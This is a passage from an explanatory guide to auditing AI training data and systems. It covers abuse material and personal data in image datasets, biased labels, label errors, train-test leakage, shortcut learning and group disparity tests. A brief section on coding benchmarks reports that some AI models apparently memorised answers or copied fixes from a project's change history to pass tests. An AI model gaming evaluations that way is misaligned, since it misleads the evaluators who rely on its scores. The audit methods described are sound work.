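LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION, consists of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Thiel searched it for child sexual abuse material in a Stanford Internet Observatory study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

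A random sample of ordinary size would have missed them. An auditor who checked 10,000 images and found all of them clean could have concluded that the rate was below 0.03%, but in a dataset of 5.85 billion that would still allow up to about 1.75 million of them. Only one entry in 5.8 million is a confirmed item, so the auditor would have needed about 17.4 million random entries (3 × 5.8 million) for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. Counting all the suspected items as genuine lowers the figure to 5.4 million.

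Thiel's team used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. The team submitted links, and the service fetched and checked the images, so the researchers never had to see them. Checking all 17.4 million images by eye, at one a second for eight hours a day, would have taken about 600 working days, and most American institutions cannot legally view abuse images even to verify them.

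Even this automated check was too slow for random sampling. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said the service accepted about five queries a second by default. At that speed, checking 17.4 million entries would have taken 40 days and produced about three matches, and checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years.

The team therefore had to search where the material was most likely to be. It first checked entries that an outsider had reported, and none matched. These entries were not a random sample, so the result could not show how much of the material the rest of the dataset might contain. The team then checked the images that LAION's software had rated most likely to be "not safe for work", and found matches. It passed these to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such images and confirm what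 they are.

The confirmed images helped locate others, because LAION-5B stores a numerical description of each image that a program can use to find the most similar ones. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of those, or about one in 22, compared with one in millions for a random draw.

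Matching also has limits, because a targeted search gives only a minimum for the number of items, whereas a random sample that finds nothing gives a maximum for the true rate. PhotoDNA recognises only images that somebody has already reported and catalogued, although the team also used a classifier that looks for new ones. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead, and a model could have trained on those images while they were still online. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

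LAION could have done much of this before release. It had filtered the data with its own keywords and software, apparently without consulting child safety experts. Thiel told Hendrix that one keyword was "underaged", a legal concept that an image model hardly recognises. LAION's safety scores, which estimated how likely an image was to be unsafe, were more useful. The overwhelming majority of the images that LAION later matched had scores above 0.99, so it already had a good list of images to send for matching.

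### What happened to LAION-5B afterwards

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. It then compared the entries with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with further hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links. In August 2024 it released the cleaned dataset, with 5.5 billion pairs of images and text, as Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024).

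The figure of 2,236 links to abuse images is an upper bound only for material that the organisations already knew about, because an image that nobody had reported would not match anything on their lists. LAION goes too far when it calls the figure an upper bound on all such links and says that it refutes much higher estimates. LAION's reason is that many of the links were probably dead. Dead links probably make the dataset less dangerous for people who download it now, but they don't reduce what earlier models may have learned from.

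Anyone who compared the cleaned version of the dataset with the old one could have extracted a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, to make the illegal links hard to pick out.

Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Thiel's group had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, was easily available until Runway ML removed it in August 2024. Auditing the dataset before training would have avoided that problem.

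A similar case came to light in October 2025 in NudeNet, a dataset of 700,000 images for training software that detects nudity. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reported that the Canadian centre had found more than 120 images of identified or known victims in the dataset, which over 250 academic works had cited or used. That is about one image in 5,800, a thousand times the confirmed rate in LAION-5B, but an auditor would still have needed a random sample of about 17,500 images for a 95% chance of finding one. Matching all 700,000 images against the known hashes would have been safer and, at five a second, would have taken less than two days.

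### Personal data in CommonPool

Personal data are far more common on the web than abuse images, so random sampling can give useful estimates of how much personal data a dataset contains. Hong and colleagues examined a random 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of CommonPool. They used software to flag possible personal information in the captions and in text inside the images, then checked flagged items by hand. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

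A keyword search for résumés produced 3,770 possible matches, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The researchers removed files that were illegible, obviously fake, or not a résumé or cover letter, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and counted the document only if at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year, matched a public profile or news report. This left 168. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, the best estimate for the whole dataset is 168,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. In some of the documents, applicants disclosed a disability, a criminal record, or their children's birth dates.

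Sample size also matters. If 168 of 12.8 million images are such résumés, a random sample of 10,000 would contain none about seven times in eight.

The audit also tested the face blurring in CommonPool's download program, which is on by default but covers only the faces that the program's detector finds. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, it detected at least one face where the first detector had found none. People then checked these images and confirmed real human faces in 854, while most of the others showed drawings or no face at all. At 854 per 100,000, a set of 12.8 billion images would include about 109 million with real faces that the first detector missed, with an interval of 100 to 119 million.

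Most of the missed faces were small, so many would be hard to recognise. But the failure was predictable, because the curators had published the detector's recall as 90.5%, meaning it missed about one face in ten in their own test. In a dataset this large, that error rate leaves a very large number of people exposed.

Both estimates are minimums. The résumé search missed documents without the right keywords and people with no public profile, and the face count left out anyone both detectors missed. The text searches also focused on English.

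The invented company can search all 12,000 of its applications, so it doesn't need to estimate. It should still expect many false alarms. Microsoft's Presidio, the tool that Hong and colleagues used, sometimes flagged random strings of digits as account or identity numbers. For card numbers, a program can discard most false alarms because the last digit is calculated from the others, and only about one random string in ten passes that test. Passwords and access keys are harder to identify because many look like any other string of characters. An auditor who finds one should remove it and warn its owner, without testing whether it works.

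### Comparing the people in the data with the people the system will judge

The data can be lawful and free of secrets but still describe the wrong people. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists on data protection, advises auditors to ask who is under-represented and whether the data come from the right period and place. It suggests starting with facts that are easy to verify. For example, if half the population is female, a sample meant to represent it should be about half female.

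A CV screener's training data should be compared with the expected applicants, not the general population, because the system will screen only people who apply. Suppose that 10% of the 12,000 training applications were for finance jobs, but the client expects 30% of next year's 50,000 applications to be for finance. Finance applicants are then under-represented in the training data by a factor of three.

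The absolute numbers are more worrying. If, as in the earlier test, 5% of the finance applicants were suitable and a fifth of those had taken a career break, the training data contain 60 suitable finance applicants, of whom only 12 had taken a career break. The model will probably assess such applicants by what it learned from warehouse applicants.

The same collection mentions a common remedy, duplicating records from the smaller group at random. Ten copies of each record would give the model 120 examples, but they would still describe the same 12 careers. Collecting more finance applications or leaving finance out of the first launch would be better. The auditor may also lack the data on sex or ethnicity needed to make these comparisons for those groups, and needs a legal basis to collect it.

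### Data from vendors and inside purchased models

All these checks are harder when a company buys its data. Suppose the invented company buys a million more CVs from a data broker, which sends 1,000 of them for inspection, and all are clean. Because the broker chose them, they are almost no evidence about the rest. The auditor should choose record numbers at random and ask the broker for exactly those records. If all 1,000 of those are clean, the rate of problems is below about 0.3%, so there could still be 3,000 bad records in the million. The auditor should also ask where the broker got the CVs, what the applicants were told, and which searches the broker has already run and what they found.

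A buyer that does not know where its data came from may be unable to act on what it finds. In 2025 Amazon made hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected child sexual abuse material in its AI training data to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In 2024 the company and its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports of all kinds, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon found the material by matching its data against known files, according to Stanford CIS, an internet law centre. Amazon said only that the data came from external sources and that it could give no further details, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. It had warned the national centre in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them. Amazon's scan recognised the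 files, but without a record of their origin, investigators had little chance of finding out who was distributing them.

When a company buys a finished model, its auditor usually can't see the training data. The screener is built on a language model, and developers of such models often don't disclose their training data. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he suspects that models with secret training data have the same problem to varying degrees.

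The auditor can try to make the model reproduce its training data. Hong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which image generators produced more than a thousand near-copies of training images and ChatGPT revealed personal information. Reproducing the data proves that the model trained on them, but failing to reproduce them is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model can train on a document without ever repeating it. If 1,000 random prompts of a certain kind produce no personal data, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on how often such prompts will do so, but no limit on how much personal data the developer used.

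The developer has access to the training data that the buyer lacks, so the buyer can make some checks a condition of the contract. The buyer can require a list of the main data sources, a description of the filters, and confirmation from an outside auditor that the developer matched its images against known illegal files. If the developer refuses, the audit report should record the training data as unexamined, because listing no problems would suggest that someone had checked.

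## Checking labels, leaks between training and test data, and shortcuts

A model can learn the wrong thing from a dataset that is lawful, complete and representative, and the flaw in the data may raise its test score. Developers usually split one set of records at random into training data and test data, so both contain the same flaws. A model that learns a flaw in training can then score higher on the test by relying on it.

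Suppose past recruiters misjudged 3% of the invented CV screener's test cases. A model that judged every applicant correctly would disagree with the recruiters on those cases and score 97%. A model that had learned to make the recruiters' mistakes would score 100%. If the mistakes were only in the training data, the correct model would score 100% and the copying model 97%, so the developer might notice the copied mistakes.

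Standard metrics can't reveal a flaw that the training and test data share, so the auditor must compare the records with something else, such as a second opinion on the labels or data from another place. The auditor checks whether the label measures what users care about, whether the labels are correct, whether information from the test data leaked into training, and whether the model could score well by using a shortcut.

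### Whether the label measures the right thing

Medical need and suitability for a job are hard to measure, so developers train models to predict something easier to record. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most, and did not use race as an input.

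The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their later outcomes. The program showed little racial bias in predicting costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions only with the label would have found little wrong.

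At the score where the program selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, probably because of barriers to care and distrust of the health system. Because of this gap, predicting costs more accurately made the program understate Black patients' illness more.

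To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the simulated increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the retrained models fell far short of 46.5%.

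The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the training method. Doctors' judgement had reduced the bias much less. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance.

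An auditor can use the same method wherever there is a second measure of the goal, comparing that measure between groups among people with equal scores. The invented screener predicts whether a recruiter would pick somebody for interview, but the client wants people who will do the job well. Performance reviews are an obvious second measure, but they exist only for people the client hired, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that race and gender bias affect supervisors' ratings too. It would be better for several experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of applications independently, without seeing the original decisions. If they often disagree, "suitable" is too vague to be a reliable label, a problem Amsterdam also had with the subjective labels for its welfare model.

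Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and why that target can stand in for the real goal. They worry that an audit that begins after this choice may certify an unequal policy. The health program, for example, would have passed a check of its cost predictions.

### Whether the labels are correct

Even when the target is right, people and programs mislabel individual cases. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in the test data of ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a method called confident learning to choose which to check.

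The researchers used models to estimate the probability of each possible label for each example, keeping that example out of the model's training data. From these estimates they calculated how often labellers had confused each class with each other class, and so how many errors to expect. They flagged that number of examples, starting with those whose given label seemed least probable compared with the best alternative. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

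On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. Across the ten datasets, an average of at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a well-known image recognition benchmark, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or nearly 6%.

These rates are minimums, because the crowd workers saw only flagged examples. Experts later reviewed 1,000 random ImageNet images that the method had not flagged and judged 16% of the labels faulty. Unflagged images made up 89% of the set, so their faulty labels added about 14 percentage points to ImageNet's rate, bringing it to nearly 20%. That figure overstates the number of false labels, because in more than half of the faulty unflagged cases the given label was right but a second label also fitted the image.

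Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 models on ImageNet against the original labels and against corrected ones. The ranking hardly changed on ImageNet as a whole, but it almost reversed on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th with the corrected labels, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger model had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. Selection may explain part of the reversal, because the corrections were drawn from the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18. In a messier test set, with about 9% of images mislabelled instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, and a developer who had only the original labels would choose the wrong model.

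Suppose the invented company uses confident learning to check the screener's 12,000 applications, and the method flags 1,200. Recruiters recheck these and find 480 wrong labels. They also recheck a random 200 of the other 10,800 and find 10 wrong, or 5%, which suggests about 540 more. The estimated total is 1,020 wrong labels, or 8.5%, with more than half in applications the method did not flag. Because the sample of 200 is small, the number of wrong labels among the unflagged applications could plausibly be anywhere from about 260 to 970.

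Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class. If recruiters consistently underrate people who have taken a career break, the chance also depends on the applicant. A model trained on their decisions would give those labels fairly high probability, so the method would flag few of them. It is therefore much better at finding careless mistakes than consistent prejudice, and the auditor still needs the independent assessments of a random sample. If the budget doesn't cover everything, Northcutt and colleagues recommend prioritizing the quality of the test labels, because they determine which model the developer chooses.

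### When the grading program is wrong

A programming problem can have many correct solutions, so AI coding benchmarks usually grade answers by running tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. These tests serve as labels, and they can be wrong too.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. It became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

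They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests depended on details that the description did not specify. One test, for instance, required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gave the function another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The tests for one problem covered three bugs, although its description covered only one.

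The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had failed. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. If no model could pass any of them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

Some models also seemed to have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Gemini did so for one problem given only its identification number. This made the faulty tests even more misleading, because a model that has memorized the answer passes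 a test that requires an unmentioned function name, even though a model that solves the problem itself fails.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken problems (27.4%), and a separate review by five engineers per problem identified 249. In one problem, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

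The best models' scores on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the problems were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. The Decoder also reports that some models had copied the solution from the project's record of changes.

OpenAI's engineers thought that the tests were too lenient in 9.4% of the problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 random problems in which leniency was the most common fault. The difference may arise because OpenAI's first filter for choosing problems to review relied partly on models' failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures. Auditors should therefore read a random sample of passes as well as failures.

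### Eight kinds of leakage

When a model has trained on benchmark answers, its score is inflated by leakage, meaning that it had information in training that it would not have in real use, or had already seen the test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. They distinguish eight types, and each could occur with the invented screener:

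| Type of leakage | How it could happen with the screener |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | The company reports a score on applications that the model trained on |
| Preparing all the data together | The company fills in missing salaries with an average over training and test applications |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | The company picks the most predictive words from all 12,000 applications before splitting them |
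| Duplicates | Somebody sends the same CV for two jobs, and one copy lands in each part |
| Inputs the model should not have | The file includes an interview room, which staff enter only after choosing the applicant |
| Data from the future | The company trains on applications from 2025 and tests on those from 2022 |
| Related cases | Somebody applies in 2023 and again in 2025 with an updated CV, and one lands in each part |
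| Unrepresentative test cases | The company drops the applications on which recruiters disagreed, which are the hardest |

Kapoor and Narayanan count the last type as leakage because it, too, makes a model look better than it would be in use, though many people would call it a sampling problem.

Leakage can have a large effect even when it involves few cases. In the earlier test, the screener found 40 of 50 suitable applicants, a sensitivity of 80%. Suppose that 15 of the 50 had applied before, that their earlier applications were in the training data, and that the screener flagged all 15. It therefore found 25 of the 35 suitable applicants who were new, or 71%. If nearly everyone who applies after launch is new, 71% is the better forecast of its sensitivity.

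A program can easily find identical files by their digital fingerprints. The company can keep all of one person's applications together in either the training data or the test data. The company can also train the model on applications from 2021 to 2024 and test it on those from 2025, which is closer to how it will use the screener. To find inputs that the model should not have, the auditor can check how well each field predicts the label on its own. If a field predicts the label almost perfectly, someone who knows when staff fill it in needs to explain why. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it.

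Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research that predicts civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. Of the 124 papers in their search, 12 made predictions of this kind, tested them on separate data and shared their complete code and data. They found leakage in four of the 12, all published in leading journals, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were better. After they corrected the errors, the complex models had no advantage in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

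Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about possible leakage, and report that the sheet would have revealed the errors in all four papers. But nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, so an auditor should ask for both.

### Shortcuts, and the COVID-19 X-rays

A dataset with correct labels and no leakage can still contain a shortcut. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes skin images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. Doctors use rulers to track a tumour's growth, so rulers often appeared in the cancer clinic's images, and a model could learn to associate them with cancer.

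Suppose that half the images in a dataset show cancer, and that a ruler appears in 80% of the cancer images and 20% of the others. A program that looks only for the ruler is right about 80% of both groups, so its accuracy is 80%. The strength of the link is the mutual information between the ruler ($A$) and the label ($Y$), which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With two equally likely classes, the uncertainty $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Once the program knows whether there is a ruler, the odds are 80 to 20, and less uncertainty remains:

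$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A) = 1 - (-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

The program would still be 80% accurate on test images from the same two clinics. Its accuracy would fall to 50%, no better than a coin toss, in a clinic where doctors use rulers equally often for both groups. It would fall to 20% if the percentages were reversed, with rulers more common in harmless cases.

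Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from one US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

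To find out what the models were using, the researchers mapped which parts of each image affected the prediction most. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. When they swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, each image's prediction moved towards the class where its new marker was more common. Swapping the markers changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

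Testing at another hospital would not have caught every shortcut. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model that relied on it could still do well on outside data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast. It found them in the one collection assembled by computer scientists and in none of the three curated by medical professionals. However, one of those three was BIMCV, a Spanish collection. DeGrave and colleagues had trained models on positive images from BIMCV and negative images from another Spanish source, and those models still did badly on images from elsewhere.

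### How G-AUDIT ranks possible shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues had to train models before they could find the shortcuts. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) look for them in the dataset itself, using G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. They start with the attributes recorded for each case, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, and measure two properties of each attribute.

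*Utility* is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for chance and scaled so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. The auditor can calculate it from the records alone.

*Detectability* is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. Even if a hospital's name predicted the disease perfectly, it would be harmless if nothing in the image revealed the hospital. To measure detectability, the auditor divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them to predict the attribute, and applies it to the part left out. The auditor repeats this for each part, so that every case has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Detectability is measured as the mutual information between these predictions and the attribute's true values.

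The measurement can go wrong when the label affects the input, as a disease affects an image. If an attribute is more common among cancer patients, a model can recognise the cancer and guess the attribute from it. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They labelled mostly cancer cases as having a mark that they never drew on any image, and their models still predicted the mark well above chance. The apparent detectability disappeared when they controlled for the diagnosis. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate models for cancer and non-cancer images.

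With the CV screener, the influence runs the other way, because recruiters read the CV before deciding. Separating invited applicants from the rest would create false links. Suppose recruiters invite applicants who have either a relevant degree or a referral from an employee. Anyone invited without a degree must then have a referral, so the two would seem related among invited applicants even if they were unrelated among all applicants. The auditor should therefore measure detectability across all applications together.

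Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with labels simplified to malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

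The year and the image size ranked well above the patient characteristics that fairness checks usually cover. Image size can't cause cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The models could infer the original size even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test.

In the ruler example, even a utility of 0.05 would correspond to a ruler in about 63% of cancer images and 37% of the others. G-AUDIT's optional calibration step estimates how much such a link could harm a classifier. The researchers added an artificial, easily visible mark to the images, varied the strength of its link with cancer, and trained a classifier at each strength. They then tested each classifier on images where the link was completely reversed, with the mark on every benign image and no malignant one. At the utility of the year and image size,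 AUC fell by about 0.2, which could take a classifier from 0.9 to about 0.7. The real loss would probably be smaller, because few clinics would have a completely reversed link.

In two of three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language about patients in hospital notes, G-AUDIT gave the medical specialty a higher utility than race or sex. A model that relied on the specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

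### What G-AUDIT misses

G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes. The ISIC 2019 analysis did not include rulers or doctors' ink marks, so it could not have identified either as a shortcut. Pavlak and colleagues could assess both in a related dataset only because other researchers had published extra records of where they appeared. The Jerusalem Post reports that one model produced 40% more false positives when ink marks were present.

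Drenkow and colleagues left out every image that was missing even one of the attributes, so if one clinic kept poor records, most of its images could be excluded from the analysis. Skin colour had a utility of zero, which means that it did not predict cancer in this dataset, but a classifier could still make more mistakes on darker skin.

The method also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate clue. Age scores fairly high on utility, and doctors also consider it when they assess a lesion. Suppose a recruitment agency supplied some of the screener's training applications, with its name at the bottom of each CV, and recruiters interviewed most of its candidates. The name would have high utility and high detectability. It may be a useful clue, because the agency had already selected good candidates, but it would stop being useful if the agency became less selective. Someone who knows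 how the client hires has to decide whether the screener may use the name.

A high ranking also doesn't prove that a particular model uses the attribute. To find out, the auditor can remove the agency's name from a few hundred CVs and score them again. To find attributes that nobody recorded, the auditor can read the CVs on which the screener was most confidently wrong and look for shared features, such as a template or file format. If the auditor finds one, the company can record it for all 12,000 applications and run G-AUDIT again.

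## Comparing results across groups and across decisions

A system can work badly for some people even if its data pass every check. To detect this, the auditor runs the finished system on test cases and calculates the results separately for each group, place or type of decision, a step called disaggregation.

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made this method widely known. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but it reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have shown smaller gaps, because each comparison would have averaged darker-skinned women with people the programs classified more accurately.

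### Which result to compare

In its first test, the invented CV screener flagged 116 of 1,000 applicants, and 76 of those 116 were unsuitable. An auditor can turn counts like these into several measures for each group:

- The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects: 116 / 1,000, or 11.6%.
- The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the screener selected 14.5% of another group, the ratio would be 11.6 / 14.5, or 0.80.
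- The *false discovery rate* is the share of selected people who are unsuitable: 76 / 116, or 65.5%.
- The *false positive share* is the number of unsuitable people selected, divided by everyone in the group: 76 / 1,000, or 7.6%.

The false positive rate is the same 76 people divided by the 950 unsuitable applicants, or 8%. The names of these rates are easy to confuse, so an audit report should always give the fraction along with the name.

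The best measure depends on who suffers from a mistake. If a hiring screener selects an unsuitable applicant, a recruiter wastes time on an interview, but if it rejects a suitable one, that person may miss out on a job. The auditor should therefore compare sensitivity, the share of suitable applicants selected, between groups. In fraud detection, false positives matter more because they can lead to investigations of innocent people. Amsterdam had to choose among such measures for its welfare model.

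An auditor can calculate selection rates and impact ratios without labels, even when past recruiters' judgements are unreliable. But they don't measure whether the system picks the right people, so a program that selected applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

In the United States, the usual threshold for the impact ratio is 0.8. It comes from guidelines on employee selection that four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantial disadvantage for a race, sex or ethnic group. The rule helps the agencies decide which cases to investigate. An employer with a low ratio may still have acted legally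 if its selection procedure is relevant to the job.

A low ratio can also be a matter of luck, particularly when few people have applied. The auditor therefore adds a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap between two groups with the gap that chance would typically produce. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the selection rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants, the auditor first calculates the selection rate for both groups together, $\hat{p}$, and then the test statistic $z$:

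$$\hat{p} = \frac{s_1 n_1 + s_2 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}, \qquad z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

If the system selected both groups at the same underlying rate, $z$ would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. A gap that puts $z$ beyond those limits counts as statistically significant.

Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant $z$ makes sense because each condition compensates for a weakness in the other. With 50,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 58% and 57% give a significant $z$ of 3.2, but the ratio is 0.98 and the difference would hardly justify an investigation.

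The federal guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that they are inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The government's personnel office then removed references to them from its hiring rules from 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not amend Title VII, which itself covers neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a group. A company can also adopt 0.8 as its own audit standard whatever the agencies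 do, if it does so before seeing the results.

### A balanced average from two unbalanced jobs

Suppose the client wants the invented screener only to remove the weakest applications, so the company lowers the threshold and the screener now passes most applicants on to a recruiter. The auditor tests it on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups for each job:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | $z$ (size only) |
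|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 0.81 | 7.5 |
| Finance | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 0.70 | 6.8 |
| Both jobs | 1,150 of 2,000 (57.5%) | 1,150 of 2,000 (57.5%) | 1.00 | 0 |

The screener selects both groups at the same rate overall, but it fails the four-fifths rule for finance jobs. Group B's higher selection rate for warehouse jobs does not help group B applicants who want finance jobs.

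The warehouse result narrowly passes the rule, even though its gap is also 15 percentage points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its ratio is higher because both selection rates are higher. Comparing rejection rates instead makes the warehouse disparity look larger than the finance one. The screener rejects 35% of group A's warehouse applicants and 20% of group B's, a ratio of 1.75. For finance, it rejects 65% of group B's applicants and 50% of group A's, a ratio of 1.3. Impact ratios alone would hide this reversal, so the report should also include the rates.

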